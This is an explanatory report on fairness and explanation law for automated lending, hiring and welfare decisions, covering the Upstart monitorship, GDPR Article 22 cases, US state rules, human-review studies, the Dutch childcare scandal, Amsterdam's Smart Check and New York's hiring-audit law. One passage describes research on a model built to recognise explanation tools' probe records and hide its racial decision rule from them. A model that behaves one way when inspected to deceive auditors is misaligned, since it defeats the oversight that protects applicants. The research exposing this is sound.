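The best-known dispute over such a tolerance involved Upstart, an American company whose model helps banks decide on personal loans. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart quoted a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, a higher price than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Later that year Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to have the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax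 monitor the model.

The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants, and it identified alternative models that narrowed the gap with a small loss of accuracy. It proposed treating an alternative as comparable if its accuracy fell within the range of uncertainty around the original model's accuracy. Upstart did not accept that this required it to adopt a less accurate model. The two sides were at an impasse when the monitorship ended in 2024.

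Upstart describes the search for alternative models as a priority from the beginning in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*. In adversarial debiasing, a second model predicts each applicant's group from the lending model's output, and training penalises the lending model when those predictions succeed. The disagreement was about which of the resulting models were good enough.

The monitor's proposal prevents a lender from rejecting an alternative over a difference that may be noise, but it makes the tolerance depend on how much data the lender has. If a model is 82% accurate on 2,000 test applicants, the usual 95% margin is about 1.7 points either way, compared with about 0.17 points for 200,000 applicants. A large lender could therefore reject an alternative over a much smaller loss of accuracy than a small lender could, although the loss might matter no more to its business. A tolerance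 expressed in money or defaults would avoid this, but somebody would have to choose the amount.

### One pair of models under different standards

Suppose the lender's search produces this alternative, and the results hold on fresh data:

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates, groups A and B | 65% and 40% | 60% and 45% |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Loans repaid | 945 | 940 |
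| Loans not repaid | 105 | 110 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 81.5% |
| Profit, if one default cancels three good loans | 630 | 610 |

The gap shrinks from 25 points to 15, while accuracy falls by half a point and profit by about 3%. If courts applied the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 reading of employment law to loans, the lender would win, because the alternative costs more and so is not "equally effective". The office reasons that refusing an alternative with no drawbacks suggests a hidden intent to discriminate, while refusing a costlier one suggests only a wish to avoid the cost. That reasoning makes less sense if the law aims to remove avoidable barriers, because 50 more approvals in group B may justify five extra defaults.

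Older American standards leave more room for argument. The National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes the test that applied to lending until July 2026. A lender's practice had to meet a legitimate business need that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. An applicant might have relied on the word "reasonably" here, though "as well" would have favored the lender. In a pending lawsuit, the National Fair Housing Alliance asks a court to set aside the rule that removed this test.

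Hays and colleagues contrast two federal positions on housing. In 2020, the housing department said an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", so the parties would argue over whether 3% of profit is material. In 2023, it said an alternative does not fail simply because it costs somewhat more, which would give the applicant a better chance.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a shorter version of Black and colleagues' argument, interprets business necessity more strictly. Under this reading, a model is not "necessary" if reasonable effort would have uncovered an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. The lender could reply that the alternative is slightly less accurate, but it would also have to show that it had searched reasonably. If it had never searched, it could lose before the applicant proposed any alternative.

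In Europe the lender would have to prove that its model is necessary and proportionate. It could argue that no alternative prevents defaults quite as well, but the court could still find the remaining harm to group B excessive for such a small benefit. Cost alone is also a poor defense, since the Court of Justice held in *Hill and Stapleton* (1998) that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more. British courts take a similar view.

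| Standard | Who has to prove the point about alternatives? | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Legal Counsel, 2026 | Applicant | Lender |
| Regulation B before July 2026 | Usually the applicant | Uncertain, leaning towards the lender |
| Housing department, 2020 | Applicant | Depends on whether the cost is material |
| Housing department, 2023 | Applicant | Uncertain, leaning towards the applicant |
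| Duty to search | Lender, which must show a reasonable search | Applicant, if the lender never searched |
| EU and UK | Lender | Uncertain, leaning towards the applicant |

The European result could change if the extra defaults seriously harmed the borrowers themselves, since protecting people from loans they cannot repay is a stronger aim than protecting profit. The lender would need evidence of that harm. If its own records showed that it routinely lets accuracy fall by two points before retraining, it would also struggle to explain why half a point is too much to give up to reduce the disparity.

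## What do the rights to explanation and human review require of a system?

Data protection law also gives a rejected loan applicant the right, in many cases, to ask why the system refused her and to have a person reconsider the decision.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The idea is older than the internet economy. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour by automated processing alone. Article 22 of the GDPR now restricts such decisions in general. It applies under three conditions:

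1. An organisation makes a decision about a person.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2017 count a person's involvement only if it is meaningful, so an employee who approves every score without looking further makes no difference.
3. The decision has a legal effect, such as the loss of a social benefit, or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

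An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Regulators have interpreted necessity strictly, but the 2017 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software for the first sift.

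The rule is stricter for special category data, which includes ethnicity and health but not sex or age. A fully automated decision may use such data only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest. The Court of Justice treats some inferences as special category data, so a lender whose model uses pharmacy purchases could break this rule without asking about health.

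### *SCHUFA*: when a score is already a decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from another company, which could let the lender and the scoring company each deny responsibility. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

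The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court reasoned that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the bank would usually not know how the credit agency had produced the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

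The vendor of a hiring model could be in SCHUFA's position if employers almost never interview people with low scores. It would help the vendor if employers regularly departed from its rankings for their own reasons, but the vendor would need records of employers' decisions to show this.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: what an explanation must contain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she could not afford it. The credit agency gave her information suggesting that her credit was good.

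The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from her data to that result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data about her would have changed the result.

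A company that considers part of this information a trade secret has to submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever trade secrets are involved, as Austrian law generally did. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

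### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on it. Uber's software temporarily deactivated some accounts on suspicion of fraud, and deactivated others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions, which significantly affected drivers because they could not earn money while their accounts were blocked.

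Uber denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Ravia and Hammer (2026) write in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* that the conduct dates from 2018 to 2022 and has since stopped, and that the fine is the second highest under the GDPR.

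The authority did not have to show that Uber treated any group worse than another. Proving discrimination would have required data on the drivers' ethnicity or sex, whereas the absence of a reviewer is fairly easy to establish. The EU has since gone further. Its 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

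### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would rewrite Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission. The proposal would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

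The Council has resisted the first change more than the second. Its first draft appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted with approval. A later compromise text of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), seems to restore the wording of a right not to be subject to such decisions. But it keeps a recital under which a company may automate a decision that a human could make, provided it chooses the less intrusive of equally effective automated methods. This second change would be more useful to lenders, because it removes the best argument against relying on the contract exception.

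The existing Article 22 remains in force, and Parliament has not yet agreed on its negotiating position. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks have paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, is divided.

### Other EU rights that cover more decisions

A bank can avoid Article 22 by having an employee make a real decision with the help of a score, but two newer EU laws cover such cases. One of them, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, lets consumers obtain an explanation and a human review whenever a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data.

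Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. The right depends on the act's classification of high-risk systems, which the July 2026 amendments postponed, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. A British lender may now make fully automated decisions without showing that they are necessary for a contract or that applicants consented, as long as it has another legal basis. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use special category data.

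California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027 to decisions on jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Businesses must give notice beforehand and explain the technology's logic on request. They must also let people opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a human reviewer or another exception applies. Employers need not offer an opt-out for hiring if they use the tool only to assess people's ability to do the job, and if it works and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception therefore has a good reason to test for bias. The rules matter less to banks,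 because California's privacy act exempts much of their data.

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the state's AI act, applies from the same day. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law covers any technology that materially influences an important decision, even if an employee makes the final choice. Organisations must disclose the technology before using it and, if the result is adverse, explain its role and offer meaningful human review. Developers must supply documentation on the training data, the system's limitations and how to review its outputs. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and many first offenders get a chance to correct the violation.

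| | EU, Article 22 | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are fully automated decisions allowed? | Only under three exceptions | Yes, with safeguards, but rarely with special category data | Yes, but people can often opt out | Yes |
| Does it cover a score that an employee considers seriously? | Generally not | No | No | Yes, if the score materially influences the decision |
| Can people get a human review? | Yes, if the organisation relies on a contract or consent | Yes | Only if the business offers it in place of an opt-out | Yes, after an adverse result |

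American lenders have an older duty to explain. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision.

Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of fully automated decisions, but a 2019 amendment removed the requirement that a human conduct it. If a company withholds its criteria as a trade secret, the regulator may audit the system for discrimination. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and forbids unreasonable differences in price. It also lets people demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, and refuse such a decision if it was made by automated means alone.

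### Do these duties favour simpler models?

The easiest model to explain is one that adds up points. Suppose a lender starts everyone at 40 and approves applicants with at least 60:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income in thousands of euros + 2 × years of credit history − 10 × missed payments

An applicant who earns €30,000, has four years of credit history and missed two payments scores 40 + 15 + 8 − 20 = 43. The lender can tell her that the missed payments lowered her score by 20 points, and that without them she would have scored 63 and got the loan. Such an explanation seems close to what the Court had in mind in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

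In a neural network, the effect of a missed payment may depend on everything else in the file. The lender can still change one input, run the model again and report whether the result changes. This describes the model's actual behaviour, so the right to explanation does not rule out complex models. But there may be hundreds of changes that would have led to approval, and the lender chooses which ones to mention.

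Explanations that only approximate a model are riskier. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) tested two popular methods that probe a model with artificial records. They built a model that decided by race for real defendants but used harmless variables whenever a record looked artificial. The explanations often pointed to the harmless variables. An organisation that relied on such a method might give an applicant reasons that played no part in its decision, although the Court requires organisations to explain the procedure they actually applied.

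Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that organisations should use interpretable models for important decisions, since these are often about as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of well-defined variables. But simplicity can hurt small or disadvantaged groups. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019), Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, in their mathematical framework, any simple rule can be replaced by a more complex one that is more accurate and more equitable. For instance, a scorecard kept simple by leaving out rent payments may misjudge people with short credit histories. The law allows lenders to use the complex model, but they should be able to rerun it and explain individual results.

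Even an accurate explanation seldom reveals discrimination. An applicant who is told she was refused a loan because of two missed payments learns how to get one, but not whether missed payments predict default as well in her ethnic group as in others. An explanation helps more when it includes a variable that may be a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as postcode or part-time work, because she then knows which practice to challenge.

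### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only the score has little reason to disagree with it. For each decision, an organisation should keep:

- the data the model received, and where they came from;
- the version of the model and the cut-off, so that someone can reproduce the result;
- the variables that affected the result most;
- whatever the applicant has added or disputed;
- the reviewer's decision and reasons.

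From December 2027, the AI Act will require organisations using high-risk systems to retain the logs they control for at least six months. A careful lender would keep them longer, since applicants can still ask for an explanation or sue after six months.

Reviewers also need time and the authority to overrule the model. An override rate near zero suggests the review is a formality, though it could also mean the model is very good. The organisation again needs data covered by Article 9 of the GDPR to find out whether reviewers overrule refusals more often for one ethnic group.

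### Do human reviewers correct biased recommendations?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI systems. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some saw recommendations from a discriminatory system, others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias with the fair system, but were still influenced by their own prejudices. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

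In an American experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job candidates for 16 occupations, using names and memberships to indicate race. People who received no AI advice, or unbiased advice, picked candidates of each race at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. This is stronger evidence of the system's influence than a failure to correct its bias would be, because participants showed no racial preference without biased advice.

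But reviewers do not always defer to software. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. In the second, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. That experiment took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias.

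The best evidence for human review comes from a study of real decisions. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined four years of calls about possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, the workers said they considered each family's wider circumstances and adjusted for factors the algorithm could not take into account.

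These workers were specialists who knew the tool's weaknesses and had information it lacked, while participants in experiments mostly had the same information as the system. This probably explains much of the difference, and it is a reason to give reviewers more information than the model's inputs. In two experiments on judging defendants, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that incorrect advice harmed people's judgments more when they saw it before forming their own opinion. A lender could therefore have reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the score.

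*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. He wants agencies to prove that oversight works before they rely on it. This is reasonable, since an agency could test its reviewers in a trial that includes some deliberately biased recommendations.

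Even excellent reviewers can do little about a group disparity if they see only the cases people contest. In the running example, the lender refuses 350 people in group A and 600 in group B. If 10% of those refused in each group ask for a review and reviewers overturn one in five of the refusals they see, the lender approves 7 more people in group A and 12 more in group B. The approval rates become 65.7% and 41.2%, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 24.5. If reviewers overturned every refusal they saw, the gap would still be 22.5 points. To narrow it much further, the lender would have to change the model.

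## What happened when organisations tried to comply?

Few organisations disclose enough about their automated systems to show how they apply these rules. Three well-documented cases are the Dutch tax authority's checks on childcare benefits, a welfare fraud model that Amsterdam tried to make fair, and the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring tools.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

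The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of about 583,000 households. It pays in advance and checks claims later, which leaves the scheme open to fraud. From 2011 the tax authority's benefits office focused increasingly on catching fraudsters. It wrongly accused many parents and sometimes made them repay thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

By then the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had investigated how the office used applicants' nationality. It published its report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, in July 2020.

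Since 2013 the office had used a model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, and gave each new application a risk score between 0 and 1. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores, but could not see which indicators had raised the scores. Parents whose applications were checked could be paid late and asked for documents.

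One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, though it could not produce a high score by itself. In 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Two years later the office's director admitted that its earlier answers had been wrong or incomplete. The office had dropped the indicator in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped predict errors.

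Staff also used nationality to look for organised fraud. In 2014, after a tip about false tax deductions by 120 to 150 people, the office retrieved data on all 6,047 Ghanaian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit. Its own analysis suggested that any pattern had more to do with where people lived than with their nationality. The same year it retrieved data on all 363 Bulgarian applicants from a seven-month period, because two identity numbers from an earlier fraud case had become active again.

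The authority found the risk indicator unlawful because it was unnecessary. Nationality matters for the benefit because foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the indicator also counted against foreigners who met that condition, such as a Polish mother registered with a Dutch municipality or an American father with a valid residence permit. The office could have used an indicator that combined nationality with registration or residence status. The authority also found the fraud searches unnecessary, along with the storage of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which had no bearing on whether they qualified.

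It also held that the indicator and the fraud searches were discriminatory and therefore breached the GDPR's fairness principle. It asked whether the applicants were comparable, whether the office had distinguished between them, whether this had put some at a disadvantage, and whether it was objectively justified. A greater chance of a manual check counted as a disadvantage. The office had to prove the justification and could not.

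In this case, the authority used data protection law to act against discrimination. The EU's Race Equality Directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, and the authority did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. It relied instead on the ban on discrimination in the Dutch constitution and human rights treaties, and enforced it through the fairness principle. Parents did not have to sue or know about the model, because the authority could visit the office, question its staff and demand the model's scorecards.

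The GDPR's more specific rules were less useful. The authority decided that nationality was not special category data in this case, because a passport gives only an indication of someone's ethnic origin. It might decide differently now, because the Court of Justice has since taken a broader view of inferred data in *OT* and later cases. Article 22 did not apply to the model either, because a person reviewed every application it selected. The authority accepted this even though the reviewers did not know why the model had selected an application.

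In November 2021 the authority imposed fines totalling €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). It increased two of the three fines because the processing was discriminatory, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). It later imposed fines of €3.7 million over the tax authority's fraud blacklist. A document from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, quotes the regulator's view that the problems were structural and had persisted for years.

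Investigators could not establish how many parents the model selected because of their nationality. The office had not documented the model's training before March 2016. An employee had also deleted the results of searches that counted applications by nationality, citing the GDPR as his reason. The findings do not cover whether other indicators acted as proxies for nationality. Without the nationality indicator, the model could still have sent parents to an office whose approach the national ombudsman had already called disproportionately harsh.

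### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about these risks when it developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that the city immediately disclosed all the code and documents journalists asked for in 2023. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, also by Lighthouse Reports, gives the technical analysis.

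Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 variables, none of which was sex, nationality or ethnic background, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Its training data came from past investigations. Caseworkers had judged more than half of the applications in the data worth investigating, whereas they normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city acknowledged that these judgments were partly subjective.

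The developers compared results by age, sex, nationality, ethnic background and parenthood. Here are four measures for the first version of the model. "Wrongly flagged" means that the application did not merit investigation:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
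| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and foreigners by the others. The city chose the third measure, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. An investigator can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city rejected the second measure because it thought this reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

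The reasoning is sensible, but the chosen measure does not account for how many applicants in each group merited investigation. The figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants did not, compared with about 40% of non-Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the model would still have wrongly flagged about 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants. An innocent non-Dutch applicant could reasonably object that the burden was still uneven. The false positive rate, the last measure in the table, would have shown this difference, although equalising it would have widened other gaps.

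The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers, who were themselves biased against women.

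To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data. Among applications that merited investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities. They did the opposite for the remaining applications. This weakened the link the model could learn between nationality and suspicion, without using nationality as an input to the finished model. On the test data, the gap in the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in the second measure grew substantially, as did the disparity for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than others.

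Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, opposed the project, partly because it treated applicants with suspicion. In the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the City of Amsterdam argued that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at recognising which applications to investigate. These are good arguments against relying on caseworkers' judgment instead, but neither they nor any fairness measure could answer the objection that the city should not be searching for suspicious applicants this way at all.

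From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, and this time the investigations had real consequences. The results contradicted both of the city's arguments. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreigners. The number of investigations mostly went up, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. The city shelved Smart Check in late November 2023. The Pulitzer Center, which republished the journalists' account, says the project followed emerging best practices but was still neither fair nor effective.

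Part of the failure probably came from a cut-off that was too low for ordinary applicants, because the model had learned from data in which most applications merited investigation. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations, but would not obviously have fixed the reversed bias. The correction may have worked only for the earlier applicants, or the three-month pilot may have been too short to rule out chance in some groups. The city also could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same kind of applicants, because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' selection. Leaving a random share of applications to caseworkers would have made that comparison possible.

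Amsterdam had to avoid indirect discrimination by ethnic origin and comply with the fairness principle, but neither duty specified which measure to use. No regulator ordered the city to stop. The city also needed applicants' nationality for the correction. By the data protection authority's reasoning in the childcare case, nationality can become special category data when an organisation uses it to distinguish people by ethnic origin. Grouping nationalities as Western or non-Western could well require an Article 9 exception for that reason.

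The evidence has limits despite the city's openness. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only totals. It could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The outcome data also depend on investigators' judgments, so a bias the investigators shared could make a model look fairer or less fair than it was.

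### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City, by contrast, told employers which statistic to publish. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

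The audit must compare groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Its main statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. The calculation resembles the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it, and can keep using the tool.

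The median can be a poor guide to who gets the job. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The women's ratio is 0.92, which is the only figure the law requires. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 130 men and 70 women, the ratio among the people it selects is 0.54.

### How many employers published an audit?

Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black could find audit results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). In a larger search described in *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

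The most complete count is in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to manage applications. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

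Employers may be obeying the law despite the low numbers. Much application software only stores and sorts files, and the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly: the employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview, and publish nothing. An outsider cannot tell this employer from one that ignores the law, a problem the 2024 study calls "null compliance".

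The law also gives employers a reason to read it narrowly. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant with the first step of a disparate impact claim. If the city finds out that an employer hasn't published, the employer risks a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

### What the published audits show

Most published ratios look good. In *Null Compliance*, 96% of the 386 ratios sampled were above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits included at least one below 0.8. Both can be true because an audit contains ratios for many groups and only one has to be low. All the low ratios in the larger study involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

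Missing data make even the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s advanced, and another x applicants of unknown group might all belong to it, its true selection rate lies between

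s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

In the example with 40 of 100 women advancing, 50 more applicants of unknown sex could put the women's rate between 27% and 60%. With the men's rate fixed at 50%, the ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have true values below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from a single group. If they resembled the known applicants, the figure would be 28%.

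Some audits contain almost no information about the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit may include few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. In one case, an auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. The law also allows auditors to leave out the ratios of groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

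### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

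The city's enforcement agency relied mainly on complaints, but many would not have reached it. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls.

The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised better handling of complaints, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Their advice may be right, but their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' study.

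Stricter enforcement would produce more audits without making them much more informative. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format, a ban on overwriting old results, and audits that cover more protected groups. Local Law 144 does not require employers to test for bias by age or disability, two of the grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday.

### Why these cases may not be typical

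These cases became public for different reasons, which affects what readers can infer from them. The Dutch regulator forced the tax authority to hand over its records. Amsterdam opened its model voluntarily, at a time when it was confident the model was fair, and Upstart voluntarily agreed to outside monitoring. In New York, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so those with the worst results have the most reason to stay out of the sample.

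Other public bodies have disclosed less because they tested less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code designed to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam's failure with Smart Check is visible because the city measured it, so it is not evidence that careful testing produces worse systems.

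The cases also differ in how much data the investigators needed. The Dutch authority could see from the scorecards that nationality was used, so it did not have to calculate a disparity. Amsterdam's model had no such variable, and the bias showed up only in outcome data. The city could analyse outcomes by group because it already held its residents' nationality, age and sex. A private employer in New York usually depends on applicants to volunteer such information, and the law requires it to publish ratios but not to collect enough answers to make those ratios reliable.
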